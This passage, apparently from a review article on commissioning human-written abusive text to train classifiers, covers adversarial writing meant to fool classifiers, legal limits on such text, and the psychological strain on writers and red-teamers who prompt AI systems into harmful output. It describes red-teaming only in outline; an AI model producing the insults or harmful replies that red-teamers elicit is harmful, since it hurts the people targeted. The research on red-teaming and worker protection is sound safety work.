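Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions included definitions of harm and 18.7% when they did not. Attempts succeeded less often with medium-length instructions than with short or long ones. The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as which model was attacked.

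The results for examples and definitions are weak evidence of causation. Each of the five original texts either had them or did not, so other differences between the texts could explain the results. The experiment also measured how often attempts succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they covered, so the argument about coverage rests mainly on the review.

Feffer and colleagues say that their simulations can't replace studies with people. Human writers get tired, talk to one another and draw on their own experience, so the percentages probably don't apply to them. The general finding, that details of the instructions affect what gets written, is more likely to apply. The organisers of all five exercises wrote their instructions for people, and the copying in the 14 benchmarks shows that people respond to such details too.

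If both findings hold for abusive text, worked examples could help writers produce more difficult texts but also make them more alike. Showing each writer different examples might keep the benefit and reduce the similarity.

Anthropic asked crowdworkers to avoid obvious profanity and choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. Letting writers choose helps protect them, but it could leave gaps on subjects most people find upsetting. A team that wants to cover those subjects may have to seek out people willing to write about them.

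A project can also collect texts before choosing its categories, as one team in the interview study did with conversations it later sorted into six types of risk. This can reveal harms that nobody had listed, but the results depend more on the judgement of whoever sorts the texts.

### Invented and real abuse

Paid writers may not write abuse the way people who mean it do. GAHD's writers were instructed to use standard German, with only an occasional dialect slur, although real comments sometimes contain dialect. Six of the seven original writers were under 30, and the team recruited in only one of the three countries it wanted to cover. The writers also composed each text without a surrounding conversation, while many real insults are replies.

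These differences may help explain why training on GAHD slightly lowered scores on ordinary web posts. But the team had also deliberately collected difficult texts and changed the proportion of hateful ones, and either of these could also have lowered the scores.

Other evidence suggests that training on invented abuse does help classifiers with real posts. In the PersonaHate experiments, training on *Learning from the Worst* gave better results on real posts than training on machine-written text, though found text may have helped. Writers can also start from real posts, as the English team's writers did in their last two rounds. This probably makes their text more realistic, but they have to read more abuse.

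### Texts aimed at one classifier

Texts that people write to fool one classifier may be less useful for training the next one than their success rate suggests. The quiz project is the best test of this, because Kaushik and colleagues assigned writers to groups at random. Some tried to fool BERT, some a similar model called ELECTRA, and the rest wrote ordinary questions. All received the same basic pay and worked from the same set of passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of trick questions and ordinary ones.

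Training on trick questions usually helped with trick questions from other projects but made models worse on a varied collection of 12 outside datasets. For example, researchers trained one RoBERTa model on questions that fooled BERT and another on ordinary questions. On three older sets of trick questions, the first model gave exactly the right answer 6 to 9 percentage points more often. On the data the project started from, it was right 41.4% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the second model.

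A random sample of all the questions people wrote to fool BERT, including those it answered correctly, gave 50.6%. A team that pays for model-in-the-loop writing therefore has reason to consider keeping the texts its classifier got right.

Adding trick questions to the original training data nearly eliminated the drop in performance on that data, but the models still tended to do worse on the outside datasets. These results may not apply directly to abuse, because far more people try to get insults past a filter than try to trick a quiz program. A platform might therefore accept slightly worse results on ordinary posts to catch more of the evasive ones.

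Texts written against one model can also be difficult for others. In GAHD, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service both misclassified 315 texts. About two-thirds of these were translations of English entries that people had written nearly three years earlier to fool a different classifier. The German team had kept only translations that fooled its own classifier, so the proportion may not be typical, but the classifiers clearly shared some weaknesses.

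*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined whether texts written to fool a particular model put that model at a disadvantage in later tests. It covered only two target models and reached no firm conclusion, though people wrote harder examples when the target was stronger. Writing against an old, weak classifier because it is free may therefore be a poor way to save money.

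### Text that people did not write themselves

A buyer of hand-written text also has to trust that people wrote it. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI in their work, and one shared what appeared to be their own termination letter. Mercor, where two of them worked, said it bans language models and removes anyone it catches using them.

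Contractors who review other people's work are not allowed to use AI detectors, which are "not reliable" according to the internal guidance. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously quick work, and are told to judge the overall pattern. People can show all these signs without using AI, so this method will also produce some false accusations.

The work that Cox describes was mainly rating and reviewing chatbot replies, so it is only indirect evidence about people who write harmful text. Using a chatbot to cheat may be harder for them, because many chatbots refuse to write abuse. But datasets also need harmless texts, and almost any chatbot will write a victim's complaint about an insult. If writers use AI mainly for the harmless texts, a classifier could learn to treat a chatbot's style as a sign that a text is harmless.

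Vidgen's writers finished in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT came out, so their entries are probably their own. Anyone who commissions text today can be less sure that a person wrote it. Undisclosed AI use would also distort comparisons between human and machine writing, because a machine would have written some of the "human" examples. A writing tool that records drafts and timing would provide better evidence than an AI detector, although a writer could still retype a chatbot's text.

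### Text that the law forbids

Developers can't simply commission sexual material about children, even to train a classifier that blocks it. In Canada, section 163.1 of the Criminal Code covers writing as well as images. It is a crime to make, distribute or possess text whose dominant characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of illegal sexual activity with someone under 18. The law allows a defence for legitimate purposes such as science or education if there is no undue risk to children, but few writers would want to depend on it.

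In the United States, section 2256 of Title 18 defines child pornography as visual material. Text can still be illegal under federal obscenity law, which prosecutors have used against people who wrote stories. Neither country's law has a general exemption for text that a language model writes, so replacing human writers with a model does not remove the legal risk.

Writing instructions for violence can also be illegal. In the United Kingdom, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the writer has a reasonable excuse. The Act recognises academic research as an excuse, but a freelance writer working for a company might not qualify.

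Writers can still produce harmless examples for these categories, such as a parent asking how to report a stranger's messages to a child. For harmful examples, a developer may need help from police or child-protection organisations that can lawfully hold real ones.

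## Effects on the writers and how they are protected

Writing harmful text can upset the writer, even when the text is legal. Most research on this strain is about people who read harmful material, such as annotators and the content moderators who decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Researchers know much less about how it affects writers.

### Evidence about readers and evidence about writers

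In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* magazine that workers in Kenya had labelled passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate for OpenAI, which wanted to train a detector of toxic text. The four workers he interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. The workers read and labelled the passages but did not write them, so the report is only indirect evidence about the effects of writing such text.

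Moderators often report similar problems. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 188 moderators in which 93.1% had moderate to severe distress, and those who saw distressing material more often were more distressed. But moderators may look at thousands of images and videos a day, some showing real people being hurt, while someone who spends a morning inventing insults about left-handers sees no such material.

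Some writers do read a lot of real abuse, though. In *Learning from the Worst*, for example, writers worked from hateful posts and forums.

The closest research on writers concerns red-teaming, in which people write messages meant to make an AI system produce harmful output. Even there, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) found little empirical research on psychological effects. Red-teamers also read the system's replies, which may be abusive, while a person writing for a classifier usually gets back only a label or a score. Studies of red-teaming therefore measure the effects of writing and reading together, and may overstate the strain of writing alone.

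### Distress and pride after 45 minutes

The most detailed measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, the South Korean project on prejudice against regional universities. Sieun Kim and colleagues tested 20 people in online sessions of 120 to 150 minutes. Each session included training, a breathing exercise, a 45-minute red-teaming task and an interview. Participants filled in questionnaires just before and after the red-teaming task.

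| Measure | Change | Effect size (*d*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | < 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | < 0.001 |
| Stigma consciousness | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Group self-esteem | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No clear change | 0.27 | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No clear change | 0.08 | 0.708 |

(The last two effect sizes follow from the published test statistics.)

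Stigma consciousness is how strongly people expect others to judge them by a stereotype. Group self-esteem covers how people value their group, how they think others value it, and how worthy they feel as members. The last two fell, but participants' own opinion of their group did not clearly change.

The effect size *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, a *d* of 1.08 means that about 86% of people became more distressed, and a *d* of 0.47 means that about 68% lost some group self-esteem. These estimates are uncertain because there were only 20 participants. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.5 to 1.6 for distress and barely above zero to about 0.9 for group self-esteem. After a standard correction for testing six measures, the first three results would still be significant, but the fall in group self-esteem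 would not.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Their reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. Some participants started to believe the model's insults because they thought it had learned what people secretly think. One said of its replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

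That reaction came from reading, but writing also caused discomfort. One participant felt ashamed of trying to get the model to agree that students like them were inferior, even though its responses were never clearly biased. Another felt guilty about writing prejudiced prompts and using other people's experiences as if they were their own. People who write insults to train a classifier could easily feel the same.

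In the interviews, many participants also described a sense of agency. They were proud of their skill, felt they were protecting others like them, and no longer saw themselves only as people who use AI and trust what it tells them. Most were willing to take part again. Participants often felt both proud and hurt, and one said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry."

The evidence for agency is weaker than the evidence for distress. Kim and colleagues did not measure agency before and after the task, and people may speak well of a project when its organisers are interviewing them. The researchers suggest that personal self-esteem held steady because participants turned a painful experience into something useful. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

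The study also had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the subject. Participants found the task hard, rating their effort at 8.4 out of 10, and those who found it more frustrating had larger increases in negative emotions (a correlation of 0.54). The questionnaires may also have contributed, since they asked about discrimination just before the task. A second group doing the same task on a harmless subject, such as getting a chatbot to recommend terrible recipes, would have helped separate these causes. A third group that only read the conversations would have shown what the writing added.

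The researchers also did not test anyone again later. No participant reported lasting distress to them, but nobody knows how long the changes on the questionnaires lasted.

### Strain in longer-term work

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about people who do this work as a job. The researchers surveyed 67 moderators, labellers and red-teamers in the summer of 2023 and interviewed 22. Nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did red-teaming, and most of them also moderated or labelled content.

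Some interviewees described moral injury, lasting guilt or shame from acting against one's moral beliefs. One red-teamer read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, then used that language at work. The researchers found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

The survey figures are less alarming. On average, respondents rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare (2.56 on a scale from 1 to 7). People who worked with harmful content for more hours a week tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), and the correlation with hours at a stretch was slightly stronger (0.43). But these figures combine all 67 respondents, most of whom were moderators. Red-teamers also had less exposure than the others, with a median of 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch,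 compared with 3.5 hours at a stretch for the whole sample.

The researchers later asked 14 content workers to vote on a list of 11 challenges, and moral injury was among the three with the least agreement. Only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so the vote is weak evidence about writers. The project also recruited people still in such jobs, largely through their employers, so its results probably leave out anyone who had quit because of the strain.

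On January 17, 2025, six contractors sued the data company Scale AI and two related firms, Outlier AI and Smart Ecosystem, in a federal court in California, as Morgante (2025) reported in *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit*. They want to represent thousands of others who did similar work. They allege that constant exposure to disturbing material caused nightmares, insomnia, depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), according to *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*, a summary of their complaint.

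Much of the work described in the complaint was reviewing or answering prompts, but one plaintiff says she had to find an image to fit the category "Sex Related Crimes" and then write questions to an AI about how to hurt the woman in it. The plaintiffs also say the companies did not warn them about the work when hiring them, offered therapy but ignored requests for it, and retaliated against people who complained.

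*Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, a law firm's article in Workforce Bulletin, adds that some contractors describe hours-long conversations with an AI that kept asking follow-up questions about disturbing scenarios. The legal claims are negligence and violations of California's unfair competition law. The case was undecided when the article appeared in 2025. These accounts give only the contractors' side. Even if a court accepted every allegation, the experiences of six people who chose to sue couldn't show how often such work causes harm.

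### Why some people enjoy the work

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic report a much better experience with their crowdworkers, who enjoyed the red-teaming task and did not have significant negative emotions, according to surveys and informal feedback.

The survey described in most detail went to freelancers who reviewed finished conversations. It asked how often they had felt positive and negative emotions. Negative emotions were generally low and positive ones higher, and some reviewers said the work was fun. Because the respondents were reviewers, these ratings are mainly evidence about the effects of reading harmful text rather than writing it. The survey was also optional and went out only after a reviewer had completed ten tasks, so it missed anyone who quit sooner.

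Recruitment probably explains part of the difference between these findings. A crowdworker who disliked Anthropic's task could leave after one set of conversations, and about 50 people who stayed produced most of the data. Kim and colleagues looked for people the stereotype had already hurt. The Scale AI plaintiffs sued over injuries they say the work caused.

The choice of topic may matter even more. Anthropic's red-teamers chose subjects within their own tolerance, while the Korean participants all had to write about a prejudice against themselves. Kim's team thinks the same replies about another group might have shocked the participants but felt more distant. Participants who were happier with their university also had smaller increases in distress, which fits the idea that personal relevance matters.

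Pay doesn't explain the contrast between these two projects. The Korean participants received $38, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour, which is close to the minimum Anthropic's crowdworkers earned. The conditions attached to pay could still matter, because someone who depends on a contract may find it hard to turn down an upsetting assignment.

Duration doesn't explain this contrast well either. The clearest increase in distress came after only 45 minutes, while Anthropic's most active crowdworkers wrote hundreds of conversations each. But among the workers in *AURA*, longer hours went with worse sleep, so duration may matter more when people do similar work.

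The findings also conflict less than they appear to. The Korean participants became more distressed, but their positive emotions hardly changed and most wanted more time. If the researchers had asked only whether people enjoyed the task, many would probably have said yes. Anyone who wants to know whether writers are coping needs to ask them about distress separately, preferably both before and after the work.

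### Whether playing a malicious part is different from reading

Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries a risk that moderating other people's writing does not, because a red-teamer has to imagine being a malicious person, work out what that person would say, judge the result and start again. They call this "interactional labor" and argue that employers should treat its mental health effects as a workplace hazard.

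Studies have linked taking an active part in violence to psychological distress. US veterans who killed someone in war have more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers account for how much violence each of them saw. Slaughterhouse workers also have high rates of depression, anxiety and intrusive thoughts. One explanation is moral injury, and another is that people suffer when they don't behave like the person they think they ought to be.

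Red-teamers know that nobody is getting hurt, whereas killing is real and permanent. Pendse and colleagues argue that simulated harm can still cause stress, citing a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner when she made mistakes. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew the learner wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when they communicated with her only by text.

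That experiment shows that a simulation can cause stress while it is happening, but not that it causes lasting harm. The learner played the victim, whereas someone writing for a classifier has no victim in front of them, real or simulated. They type an insult about people from Millbrook, and the classifier returns a probability. Since the stress was weaker with text alone, it may be weaker still for these writers.

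The paper also compares red-teamers with four professions, of which acting is the most relevant to writers. Some actors have confused a character's thoughts with their own, or had nightmares about things that happened to the character. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common such problems are. Actors also use their voice and body, often to play one character for weeks, while a dataset writer might write one sentence each for 20 bigoted characters in an afternoon. A novelist writing a villain's dialogue seems a closer comparison, and Kim's team also likens the task to writing a novel.

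The other three professions are therapists and war photographers, who deal with the suffering of real people, and content moderators, who mostly look at what others have posted. Their experience supports the idea that repeated contact with harm is exhausting, but it can't show that playing a malicious role makes the exhaustion worse.

Pendse and colleagues list nightmares, intrusive thoughts and PTSD symptoms among red-teamers' problems, but they collected no new data from red-teamers. They relied on *AURA*, which did not report separate figures for red-teamers' sleep or intrusive thoughts, and on a newspaper article by two people who had done the work. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-authored *AURA*, Pendse's paper and the essay by Gillespie and colleagues. Both later works also cite *AURA* as evidence of harm, so the agreement among the three is not independent confirmation.

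Still, a few first-hand accounts fit the argument. One red-teamer in *AURA* liked using a ready-made list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". Someone who only reads abuse has no reason to wonder what kind of person they are for having thought of it. The Korean participant's guilt about writing prejudiced prompts is similar. Writing probably adds a kind of discomfort that reading lacks, but no one has measured whether this makes the work more harmful overall. Moderators who watch real violence may well be worse off than people who write fictional insults.

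### Protective measures and the evidence for them

Many protections are available, but hardly anyone has tested them on writers. Kim and colleagues used many at once and did not compare them. Warnings, screening, a time limit and the freedom to stop were in place during the task. Distress still rose sharply, though it might have risen further without them. The breathing exercise and the debriefing came after the last questionnaire, so the results don't show whether either helped.

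#### Consent and screening

The Korean participants read a warning in the recruitment notice and heard the consent form explained again before they started. People hired for ongoing work often get less information. Several workers in *AURA* found the job harder than they expected, and one called their team's job description "absurdly vague". *AURA* suggests showing new staff examples of every kind of content they will meet.

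A useful warning to writers would cover the topics, whether they will have to read real abuse, and whether they will have to write in the voice of someone who means it. Even a clear warning has limits, because people can't always predict their reactions. Some of the Korean participants laughed at the model's first rude replies and found later ones painful.

Kim's team also screened applicants with a trauma questionnaire. The team turned away seven who showed signs such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness, and gave them information about counselling. Five of the 20 people who passed still had worrying reactions, so screening can't replace support during the work. Screening may also exclude the people who know a form of abuse best. One worker in *AURA* suggested asking new staff what they are comfortable with and offering them other assignments, which would let more of them stay.

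#### Opt-outs and time limits

The Korean participants could stop at any time and keep their full payment, and only one stopped early, by ten minutes. Anthropic's reviewers saw a short preview of each conversation and could skip it. Writers paid per finished text have less freedom, because they lose time or income whenever they skip a topic. Gillespie and colleagues point out that company employees may not be able to refuse red-teaming. An opt-out therefore works best when writers can switch to another topic at the same hourly rate.

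The link between longer hours and poor sleep is a reason to limit time on harmful content, though it doesn't show that the hours cause it. Targets can undermine such limits. Many workers in *AURA* felt pressured to work long hours because their employers measured time or the number of items. A daily quota of hateful texts would put the same pressure on writers.

A safer quota could include hard negatives and contrast pairs, so that writers spend part of each day on harmless text. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend that red-teaming exercises count a model's unbiased replies as achievements too. In their study, participants succeeded only when the model insulted them.

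#### Stepping out of the role

Actors use "de-roling" exercises to separate themselves from a character after a performance. Pendse and colleagues suggest several versions for red-teamers, such as using a different username, keeping a separate computer profile, or thinking of the malicious user as another person working beside them. These ideas come from theatre teaching, and the paper does not test them on red-teamers. They cost almost nothing and seem unlikely to do harm, so a project could reasonably offer them without waiting for a trial.

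Ready-made prompts also distance writers from the abuse, since someone else invented it. Writers who edit existing posts might get some of the same distance, but they would have to read more real abuse. Instructions that assign a specific form, such as a rhetorical question, could also make a text feel more like an exercise and less like the writer's own opinion. No one has tested this on dataset writers.

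#### Debriefing and support from colleagues

People in the Korean study were debriefed on the purpose of the task and told that feeling uncomfortable was normal. For professionals, regular conversations with colleagues may help in a similar way. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which content moderators who talked to their coworkers were less distressed. Talking may have helped them, or less distressed moderators may have found it easier to talk.

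Anthropic gave its reviewers a shared chat group that included research staff, and the writers on *Learning from the Worst* had daily meetings. Confidentiality agreements can make such conversations harder for red-teamers, although Pendse's team suggests that many may not cover people's feelings about the work.

Writers may also find the work easier if they can see what it achieves. Moderators often never learn what happened after they reported something, but a classifier project can easily tell its writers, after each retraining, how many of their earlier examples the classifier now catches.

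#### Counselling

Survey respondents in *AURA* rated professional support among the most useful coping strategies, at an average of 3.9 out of 5. All of them had access to it and 72% had used it, but only five of the nine red-teamers had. Some red-teamers did the work only occasionally and felt they didn't need help. One interviewee, not necessarily a red-teamer, found the sessions a waste because discussing problems outside work wasn't allowed. Another said that people who worked for outside suppliers couldn't attend wellbeing sessions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, also describes the absence of mental health protections as a problem.

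Low use of counselling does not prove that people are fine. At the hacking conference DEFCON in 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make language models produce harmful content. The organisers considered the event safe because nobody had used the therapists on call. Gillespie and colleagues object that stigma, lack of time and fear of losing one's job can all keep people away from counselling. Those reasons apply more to employees than to volunteers, but a volunteer could still be too embarrassed to ask for help, or become upset only after going home.

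There is little evidence that counselling reduces distress in this kind of work. In research that Pendse's team cites, moderators who used mental health services were not significantly less distressed than others. However, the most distressed people are the most likely to seek help, which could hide a real benefit. Some moderators worried about upsetting the counsellor with what they had seen, or feared that the counsellor would report to their employer. A project can address the second concern by paying an independent service that shares no information about individuals.

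Employers could also monitor people's mood during the work, as researchers with training in counselling psychology did in the Korean study. This is manageable with 20 participants, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that it can turn into surveillance in a company. Alarming results could increase the employer's legal liability, which gives it a reason not to monitor closely. Anonymous surveys would reduce the risk of surveillance, but they wouldn't show which person needs help.

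### Automation and the knowledge of affected people

A language model can write harmful text without anyone having to imagine it, and NVIDIA already uses models for material that is unsafe for its annotators to produce. People still have to write the instructions and check the results, so some of the strain moves from writing to reading, but the amount of harmful text they handle can be much smaller. In the PersonaHate project, people checked only a few hundred of the machine-written texts, while the writers on *Learning from the Worst* wrote every entry themselves.

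Pendse and colleagues worry that automation will leave people with the strangest and most disturbing cases, which models can't produce because they have seen few examples. Gillespie and colleagues add that companies may give less attention to the people who remain and spend less on supporting them. Both concerns are predictions, but a team can plan for them by basing its support budget on how difficult the remaining work is instead of how many people do it.

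A bigger drawback may be the loss of what affected people know. Several of the Korean participants based their prompts on things they had experienced or heard about. One private tutor used a story about parents who wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. Another participant said that people who had never experienced the stereotype couldn't ask deeper questions about it. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did.

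The Korean study does not show that outsiders would have done worse, because no outsiders tried the task. It also suggests that models can already produce many of the insults, since participants noted 17 cases in which a model added a prejudice that was not in the prompt. Affected people may therefore contribute more by recognising harmful text and explaining why it is harmful than by supplying the insults.

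One red-teamer in *AURA* wanted people from many backgrounds to test each feature but worried about how repeatedly seeing insults about their own group would affect them in the long term. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to describe their own mistreatment can easily become exploitative.

A team can reduce this burden by having models write most of the abuse and people write only the harmful forms that the models get wrong. Affected people could describe the situations, decide how to label edge cases, and write harmless texts, such as a victim quoting an insult or a group using a reclaimed name. Human writing is likely to be valuable for these two forms because classifiers often get them wrong. Writing them doesn't require anyone to play a malicious part, although recalling an insult may still hurt.
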